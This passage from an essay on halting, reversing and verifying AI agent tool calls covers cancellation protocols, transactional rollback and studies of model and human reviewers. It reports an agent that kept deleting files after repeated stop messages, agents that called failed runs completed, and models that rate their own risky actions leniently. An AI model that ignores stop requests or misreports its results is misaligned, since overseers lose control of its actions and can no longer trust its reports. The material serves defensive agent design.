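If the user types "stop" while a tool is running, the message waits in a queue until the tool finishes and the loop starts its next pass. If a script runs for 103 seconds, a message sent after ten seconds would wait the remaining 93, when it would be too late to save anything.

OpenClaw's *Steering queue* describes how that assistant handles such messages now, which may differ from how it worked in February. By default, OpenClaw tries to pass a new message into the running task, but a call that has started always finishes first. If the model asked for several calls in sequence, OpenClaw skips those that haven't started and tells the model, but it skips none that run in parallel. The documentation also warns that a request to stop in ordinary language doesn't confirm that anything has stopped. A separate command, `/stop`, aborts the run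 and reports the outcome. On the coding service Replit, according to its *Message Queue*, queued messages wait for the active turn to finish, while a Stop button interrupts it.

A message telling the model to stop works only if the model obeys it, and the agent in the OpenClaw inbox case kept deleting after several such messages. A harness could treat the single word "stop" as a command, but not "stop emailing the Alex from sales", which needs interpretation.

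### What MCP promises about cancellation

Stopping the loop prevents further calls but doesn't affect a call that has already reached a tool. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) defines an optional request to cancel such a call. If the client and server are on the same computer, the client sends a notification with the call's ID and can include a reason. Over the web, the client signals cancellation by closing the response stream.

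The server should then stop processing, free its resources and send no response. It may ignore a cancellation notification if it doesn't recognise the ID, has already finished or can't cancel the action. None of these rules obliges a server to reverse the work it has done, or to confirm that it stopped. This leaves room for a race:

```
         Client                          Server
0.0 s    sends the refund, ID 123
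0.1 s                                    starts processing
2.0 s                                    pays the customer €40
2.1 s    user presses Stop,              sends "refunded €40"
         client cancels ID 123
2.2 s    ignores the reply               receives the cancellation,

has nothing left to stop
```

The client follows the rules when it discards the reply, because it should ignore any response that arrives after a cancellation. But that reply was the only message that would have shown that the customer had the money. The application should therefore display "Cancellation requested", not "Refund cancelled", until the harness has looked up the order. The same race can occur without a user cancelling, because clients should also cancel any request that times out.

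The Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, handles this somewhat better. Its rules, described in *Request cancellation stabilized* (2026), let the receiving side answer a cancelled request with a partial result or a standard "Request Cancelled" error. A deletion tool could use the partial result to list the files it had already removed.

### Ending the process

Terminating a program doesn't depend on the model or the tool responding to a request to stop. It's the fastest way to stop a runaway script on the user's own computer, provided that the user ends the right program. According to OpenClaw's documentation, for example, interrupting the agent while it waits for a background command ends only the waiting, and the command keeps running. Ending every program in the shop would also have no effect on a refund that the payment company had already accepted.

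A terminated program also stops wherever it is. If `refund_order` has paid the customer but not yet restocked the lamp, the stock count stays wrong until someone corrects it. The same can happen with NETCONF, a protocol for configuring routers and other network devices. Its `kill-session` command aborts operations in progress and releases locks, but IETF's *RFC 6241 Ambiguity* explains that it restores the old configuration only if the device was processing a confirmed commit, a special kind of change.

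### Transactions and compensating actions

Databases avoid half-finished changes with transactions. A program prepares its changes where nobody else can see them, then either commits, which makes them all permanent, or rolls back, which discards them all. If the shop's database marks an order as returned and adds the lamp to the stock in one transaction, neither change takes effect if the system crashes between the two steps. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends the idea to an agent's whole task, which commits only if the outcome meets its conditions.

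Rollback works only if one system controls all the changes. A shop can't roll back a booking in a courier company's database, but it can cancel the booking. The cancellation is a compensating action, a new action that offsets an earlier one. Since 1987, database researchers have used the term "saga" for a sequence of steps that each have a compensating action. If a step fails, the program compensates for the completed steps in reverse order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. An agent that has booked a flight and then an airport transfer should cancel the transfer first, while it can still look up the flight linked to the transfer.

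Compensation doesn't undo every effect of an action. The courier may keep a fee, and another customer may have missed the slot. The compensating action also has to be correct. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system called SagaLLM, in which a language model generates the compensating actions when it plans the work. A model that confuses euros with cents when it writes an action could easily do so again when it writes the reversal. Another system, STRATUS, leaves reversals to a separate undo agent with a stack of executed actions. *POLAR* objects to both systems because people can audit a reversal only after the system has carried it out.

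### Changes that revert unless someone confirms them

An engineer who reconfigures a router from a distance can accidentally cut off their own connection, and then has no way to send the command that would undo the change. NETCONF's confirmed commit solves this by making reversal the default:

1. The device applies the new configuration and starts a timer.
2. The engineer checks that the network works and that the device is still reachable.
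3. If all is well, the engineer sends a second commit, which makes the change permanent.
4. If the second commit doesn't arrive in time, the device restores the old configuration.

The protocol's text, as quoted in RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2013), makes that last step mandatory. The time limit is ten minutes unless the engineer chooses another, according to Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF*. The device also reverts if the engineer's session ends early, unless the engineer marked the change to outlast it. In that case, according to Kent's *RFC 6241 Ambiguity* (2019), only the timer or an explicit `cancel-commit` can abort the change.

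A stop button helps only if someone notices the mistake and reaches the button, whereas this design undoes the change if nobody does anything. It would also suit many agent tools. For example, a tool that changes the shop's prices could restore the old ones after ten minutes unless the harness had read the new prices back from the website and found them correct. If the network lost the confirmation, a good change would be reverted, which is inconvenient but rarely serious. The protection is much weaker if the harness automatically confirms every change without checking it, because a wrong price then becomes permanent as long as the connection holds. And if a customer has bought a €120 lamp for €1.20 before then, restoring the price doesn't cancel the order.

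### Atomix and other transactional systems for agents

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, February 2026) combines several of these ideas in a layer between the harness and the tools. A small adapter for each tool declares what data the tool touches and whether its effects can be reversed. Atomix then handles the effects in three ways.

| Effect | Example | When it happens | If the transaction aborts |
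|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | hotel reservation | at once | Atomix runs a compensating action |
| Bufferable | writing a local file | at commit | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | confirmation email | at commit | Atomix never sends it |

While an email waits, the model receives a message that it is queued. When all calls in the transaction have returned, the harness seals it, so nothing more can join. Atomix must then make sure that no earlier work by another agent can still interfere. It gives each transaction a number *e* in order of starting, and keeps a marker *F*(*r*) for every resource *r*, such as an order. The marker reaches *e* only when all lower-numbered transactions that touch *r* have finished. A transaction may commit only if

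*F*(*r*) ≥ *e* for every resource *r* that it read or changed

Suppose one agent is cancelling order 1182 while a second, which started later, is changing the order's delivery address. The second agent has to wait for the first. If the cancellation changes data that the second agent relied on, Atomix aborts the address change and the second agent tries again. In 100 runs with four agents working on the same orders, Atomix committed no conflicting changes, compared with about five per run when each call locked the data only while it ran.

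Mohammadi and colleagues also tested recovery on 30 customer service tasks from τ-bench, with a 30% chance of a fault at every call. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks with no leftover effects, while six alternatives completed 0% to 7%. A seventh, which restores saved progress and replays the calls, completed 53%. The difference between it and Atomix is one task, which is too small to show that Atomix is better.

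The methods differed more in the email test. In 500 trials, the agent tried to send an email in a transaction that later aborted. Compensation alone let 400 of these emails out, because a sent email can't be unsent, and restoring saved progress let out 200. Atomix let out none, and it delivered all 500 emails in matching trials where they were supposed to be sent. Two older methods did equally well, but needed 30 to 50 lines of code per tool, against 17 for an Atomix adapter. When the researchers deliberately declared the email tool as the wrong type, 300 emails went out. Atomix also can't protect against a call that bypasses its adapters, and the prototype runs only within a single process.

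*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, June 2026) applies a similar design to whole tasks. The system makes file changes in a private copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. Before committing, it checks everything together, including where the data in each message came from. In one test, a clean-up command stayed within its permitted folder but would have deleted an unusually large number of files. Cordon discarded the pending deletions because they exceeded a limit.

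This is the automatic limit that the 48,000 files needed. Cordon also lets commands write only inside the copy, which should stop a deletion from following a link out of it. However, the prototype runs on macOS and Linux, not on Windows, where junctions exist. In the main test, Cordon intercepted all 45 risky workflows, compared with 14 for a set of existing defences. The same researchers built those workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so its rate is likely to be lower elsewhere.

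The rollback results are perhaps more useful, because many programmers would rely on Git. After a failed step, Cordon restored the files in about 4 milliseconds, and the work could resume in all 15 trials. Git's `restore` command left a median of 73 differences, mostly files that Git wasn't tracking, and the work couldn't resume in any trial. With an added clean-up of untracked files, the work could resume in 12 of 15 trials. The other three failed because Git hadn't restored the files' permissions.

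### Where stopping and undoing fail

Holding back an email protects the shop only until the email is released. Suppose a transaction ends with two irreversible actions, a bank transfer and an email that announces it. Atomix releases them one after the other. If it sends the email first and the transfer then fails, the customer has been told about money that won't arrive. Sending the transfer first is better, since a missing email does less harm, but in either order the first action can succeed and the second fail. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that preventing this would take cooperation from the bank and the email server, which ordinary services don't offer. Atomix therefore retries a limited number of times, stops, and records what went out and what didn't.

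An interruption partway through a change causes a different problem, because the harness can't undo an action without knowing whether it happened. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran 2,880 pairs of trials that were identical except that one of each pair lost the reply to a completed action. The agents succeeded in 83.5% of the undisturbed trials. Of the tasks they could do undisturbed, they recovered from the lost reply in only 46.7%. One method kept a local journal of every action but couldn't check with the service what had happened. It recovered in 43.9% of cases, barely more than the 42.8% for simply retrying. Retries, idempotency keys and the journal all failed on the tasks tested when the fault occurred halfway through a change with several parts.

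The main study used two small models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, though commercial models showed the same gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault. *UndoBench* also defines a class of faults that occur during compensation, but the experiments don't cover it.

Backups fail if the agent can delete them along with the original. In the 48,000-file case, the project's Git history was in the folders that the script emptied. Git's index still listed 7,221 files, but their contents were gone. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) distinguishes a local repository from an independent backup. PocketOS recovered its database only because the hosting company kept further copies elsewhere. Even a copy on another computer is at risk if the agent has a password that lets it delete files there. Claude Code's built-in undo would not have helped in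 the 48,000-file case either. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi*, citing the product's documentation, reports that the undo covers changes made with the agent's own editing tools but not deletions through Bash.

Finally, an undo command that the model writes is another tool call, which can be cut off, name the wrong order or time out just like the first. This is a particular problem with services outside the computer. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a sandbox that rolls back local files, adding about 1.8 seconds per operation, but notes that if an agent has rented a server, undoing this requires another request to the provider to shut it down.

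The undo tool in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) avoids some of these errors by accepting only one argument, the reason for going back, so the model has no identifier to get wrong. But the model still has to decide to call it. The tool's instructions suggest calling it when, for example, the model now believes that its work rests on a wrong assumption. An agent that believes it is clearing out a test folder has no reason to call the tool until the files are gone. It's safer for the harness to store the undo action before running the original call, and to carry out the undo without asking the model.

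## Who can notice the error, and what checking costs

A program can restore a deleted file without any record of why the deletion was wrong, but something or someone has to detect the error first: the model that wrote the call, a second model, a person or an ordinary program. Much of the disagreement between the four views is about how well each of these detects errors, how much money and time the checking takes, and how much work it blocks.

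### Showing the model both versions of its call

If a model could see the call a tool received, it might spot any difference from the call it sent and correct it. Yang and colleagues tested this on 135 tasks, each a chain of three to seven interdependent calls. Each tool result included the call as sent, the call as received and the hop that had changed it. The models were Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, both from 2024.

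The extra information made no significant difference in any comparison (p ≥ 0.5). With it, the two models solved 7 and 12 of the 135 chains on one PowerShell launch, and 0 and 3 on another. Repairing the path with INTACT added 12 and 17 solved chains on the first launch.

This experiment doesn't establish Yang and colleagues' conclusion that an agent can't repair the path from inside. The score counts only correct final answers, so a model that detected the missing quotation marks but couldn't get them past PowerShell would score the same as one that detected nothing. The researchers also didn't test stronger models this way. In QuoteBench, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working commands for an extra shell layer once it had information about the layer, so a strong model might well use the evidence.

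A warning can even make a model perform worse. When Qwen2.5-Coder-32B got a description of the path in advance, it passed 36 task pairs instead of 50. It had started joining commands with `&&`, which the old version of PowerShell rejects.

A model's own report of success is also weak evidence that it succeeded. On the benchmark's hazardous tasks, agents reported 665 of 949 failed runs as completed.

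Seeing both versions would also be no use for the 40-cent refund, where they are identical.

### Models that review their own actions

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models judge an action differently when they have just taken it themselves. Ten models, up to GPT-5, rated actions for correctness or risk. They gave each rating in the same response as the action, in answer to a follow-up question, or in a new conversation where the action appeared as text from the user.

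In one test, the models wrote fixes for real software bugs, and the projects' own tests showed which fixes worked. In a fresh conversation, the models rated a working fix higher than a failing one in about 99% of comparisons. This fell to 92% when the rating came from a follow-up question and 89% when it came within the same response, mainly because the models gave failing fixes higher ratings. In an email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when asked straight afterwards. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

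More reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias. Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the action barely changed its ratings, so the bias seems to come from the conversation itself. A simple remedy is for the harness to copy the action into a new conversation and ask there. Khullar and colleagues also cite Tsui and colleagues (2025), who found that models corrected errors from outside sources but missed identical ones in their own output. The tasks were short, so the bias could be larger or smaller in a long agent session.

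Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that follows the same principle. Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for approval. When the developers added both to its input, the classifier did worse on a set of real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. But without tool results, it can't determine whether the agent looked up an identifier or made it up.

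### Checks with the same blind spot

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of wrong calls. If their misses are independent, both miss the same call 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. But if they have the same blind spot, they miss the same calls, and together they still miss 10%. Most real pairs are somewhere in between. If both checks have the miss rate *m* and their misses have the correlation ρ, then

P(both miss) = *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

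*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this correlation for models that had to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. With *m* = 0.1, the formula puts the chance that both models miss an error at 0.01 + 0.56 × 0.09 ≈ 6%. The second model would then catch about 40% of the errors the first one missed, while an independent check would catch 90%. Errors in judging tool calls may be more or less correlated than this.

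Choosing a second model from a different company doesn't seem to help. The average correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and 0.40 between Google's own Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a frontier model and a small open-weight model, but the small models were right 66% of the time. A panel that mixed both kinds reached 91.5% accuracy by majority vote, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

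Larger panels soon stop adding much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

where *k* is the number of models and φ the average correlation of their errors. With *k* = 9 and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.18 votes, and no number of similar models could exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Some of those answers may be defensible, because "right" meant the majority view of 100 people and many of the items were ambiguous. Still, the pattern isn't limited to one test. Kohli cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who compared more than 350 models and found that on some benchmarks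 they agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time.

A blind spot can also come from the information a model is given. Two models that read the same incomplete schema share its gaps, even if one works in a fresh conversation. A simple program that reads the payment company's own record uses a different source, so it's more likely to catch what the models missed.

### People who approve too often

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't show carelessness, because if 97 of 100 commands are harmless, a careful user will approve 97. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything, but they may disagree with plans more often than with commands.

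Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work through coding sessions, and in each session replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

There are reasons for some caution about these numbers. Anthropic published them to justify a change to its own product, and the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own code. Part of the decline could also be a selection effect, if the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. Air traffic controllers near airports did much better, catching 49 of 81 wrong read-backs, but they are trained to listen for errors as part of their job.

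Evidence from real accidents supports this. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For instance, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. Damage reports can't show how often approval works, because people don't report accidents that were prevented.

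People also switch the prompts off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A harness that stops asking after enough approvals could therefore remove the check for people who were approving out of habit or fatigue. The paper suggests that prompts should show whether an action is recoverable, with stronger warnings for those that aren't.

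### What would settle who can notice

The obvious test is to repeat the experiment by Yang and colleagues with current models and score noticing separately from repairing. Before writing its next call, the model would state whether the received call differed in meaning from the one it sent. Some calls would arrive unchanged, to measure false alarms. If current models spot nearly every difference and then finish about as many tasks as they do on a repaired path, showing them the received call is enough. If they spot the differences but can't work around them, the harness has to do the repair.

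Two recent study designs are a good starting point for studying whether people notice the error. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens. Two of the screens gave the same facts, one in chronological order and the other organized around the action's consequences, so any difference in results between them comes from the presentation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) takes people through a simulated day with 18 actions. Some participants are asked to approve every action, others are asked only when the assistant is unsure, and a third group sets standing rules in advance.

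Neither design can measure fatigue. The first has 12 decisions per person and the second has 18 actions, far fewer than the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers did worst. A decisive trial would run for weeks in people's own work, with rare, harmless planted errors. It would randomly vary how often people must approve an action and whether they see the emitted call or the tool's read-back. If people who see the read-back still catch most errors after hundreds of prompts, the case for approval before acting is strong. If people catch only 5% whichever they see, the shop should save approval for a few actions and leave the rest to programs.

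### The verifier tax

A check can catch errors and still not be worth using. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, tested this on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench with two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. They ran 2,970 conversations in three set-ups. In the first, the harness ran every call immediately. In the second, the same model played three roles: a planner, an actor that wrote the call, and a verifier that could reject the call and give a reason. The third set-up added the company's rules to the verifier's prompt.

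A task counted as a success if the database ended up in the right state. It counted as a safe success only if the agent also followed the rules, which meant checking the customer's identity, getting a clear yes before irreversible changes, and not making up values. The table compares the simplest set-up with the third.

| | Success, no verifier | Success, verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, verifier | Tokens used |
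|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.0 times |

The verifier at least doubled token use in every row but hardly changed the success rates. The largest gain in safety was four points, for GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks, where overall success fell by about three points. Both changes are small for samples of this size.

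This is odd because the verifier did reject bad calls. On the shop tasks with GPT-OSS-20B, it stopped 94.1% of the proposals that broke a rule. Sah and colleagues blame the actor, which rarely found an acceptable alternative after a rejection. That is probably only part of the explanation. Conversations with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, and those with neither succeeded only 21.3% of the time, so most of the tasks that failed after a rejection would probably have failed anyway.

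The verifier may also have missed errors because its prompt told it to approve every tool that searches for data. Made-up identifiers were the most common violation. In one run without a verifier, a customer hesitated to give any details, so the model looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the tool accepted it. A verifier that followed its prompt would have approved this lookup. Sah and colleagues propose having a program reject any identifier that doesn't appear in an earlier tool result. This would take almost no compute per call, but they haven't tested it.

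The results provide little evidence about larger models, or about a verifier that differs from the actor. But they show that counting blocked calls isn't enough, because an agent can have nearly all its bad proposals blocked and still almost never finish a task safely.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that a call is wrong, *L* the loss if it goes through, and *d* the share of wrong calls that the check detects. Each check costs *c*. The check also blocks a share *f* of the correct calls, and each false block costs *w*, for example in staff time. Without the check, the average loss per call is *pL*. With it, the average cost is

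*c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fw*

The three terms are the price of the check, the errors it misses and the correct calls it blocks. The check is worth having if this total is less than *pL*, which simplifies to

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *w*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of the shop's calls are wrong and the check detects 80% of them. The check costs €0.05 per call and blocks 3% of correct calls, and each blocked correct call costs €10. The right-hand side is then 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.03 × 10 ≈ €0.35.

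- If a wrong call loses €500, the check saves 0.01 × 0.8 × 500 = €4.00 per call on average, so it's well worth having.
- If a wrong call loses €1, the check saves €0.008, and the shop is better off without it.

The break-even loss is about €43, so checking a €40 refund would cost slightly more than it saves on average. False blocks account for €0.30 of the €0.35 cost, so reducing them would save far more than making the check itself cheaper.

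Some of the invented numbers can be replaced with measured ones. Anthropic's classifier has two stages, a fast filter that blocks when in doubt and a slower review of whatever the filter flags. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. On 52 real actions that had gone too far, the filter alone missed 6.6% and the two stages together missed 17%. With only 52 cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. The next table applies the rule using these rates and those of Anthropic's testers, and keeps the invented values for everything else.

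| Check | Detects | Blocks wrongly | Worth it above a loss of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 80% | 3% | €43 |
| Auto mode, fast filter alone | 93.4% | 8.5% | €95 |
| Auto mode, both stages | 83% | 0.4% | €11 |
| Person, early in a session | 17% | 3% (assumed) | €204 |
| Person, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 3% (assumed) | €694 |

The two-stage version misses more errors than the filter alone, but it costs less overall if a wrong call costs less than about €770. Above that, the extra errors the filter catches are worth its many false alarms. The €0.05 figure for a person's check covers five seconds at €36 an hour, which understates the cost because reading a command properly takes longer.

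The rule treats each call separately, which is a mistake when people do the checking. If the shop also asks staff to approve every €1 correction, they may pay less attention to the €500 refunds. A fall in detection from 17% to 5% would cost an average of 0.01 × 0.12 × 500 = €0.60 per large refund, on top of the time spent on the small corrections.

The rule also relies on averages. If the refund tool confuses euros with cents, it will be wrong on every call until someone fixes it, so the first calls to a new or updated tool should be checked even if the average doesn't justify it. So should any call that could cause a loss large enough to close the business, even if that loss is very unlikely. The rule also assumes that catching an error adds no further cost, but *The Verifier Tax* suggests that it can, because the agent may fail to complete the task after a block, leaving a person to do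 it. For a read-back after acting, *L* should include only the part of the loss that the shop can still recover.

Checks by ordinary programs do well under the rule. INTACT adds almost no overhead per call, so it is worth using even where losses are small. But a low *c* doesn't help with errors where *d* is zero, such as a wrong unit.

The false-block rate is the quantity most worth measuring. With the other invented values unchanged, a check on €40 refunds saves money only if it blocks fewer than about 2.7% of correct calls. A company could settle the question of cost by randomly assigning real agent tasks to no check or to a check by a program, a separate model or a person, then adding up the losses, tokens, staff time and abandoned tasks for each. Advocates of using read-back everywhere would be right if checking every call gave the lowest total. If checks lowered the total only for expensive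 or irreversible actions, the shop should check those and let the €1 corrections through.
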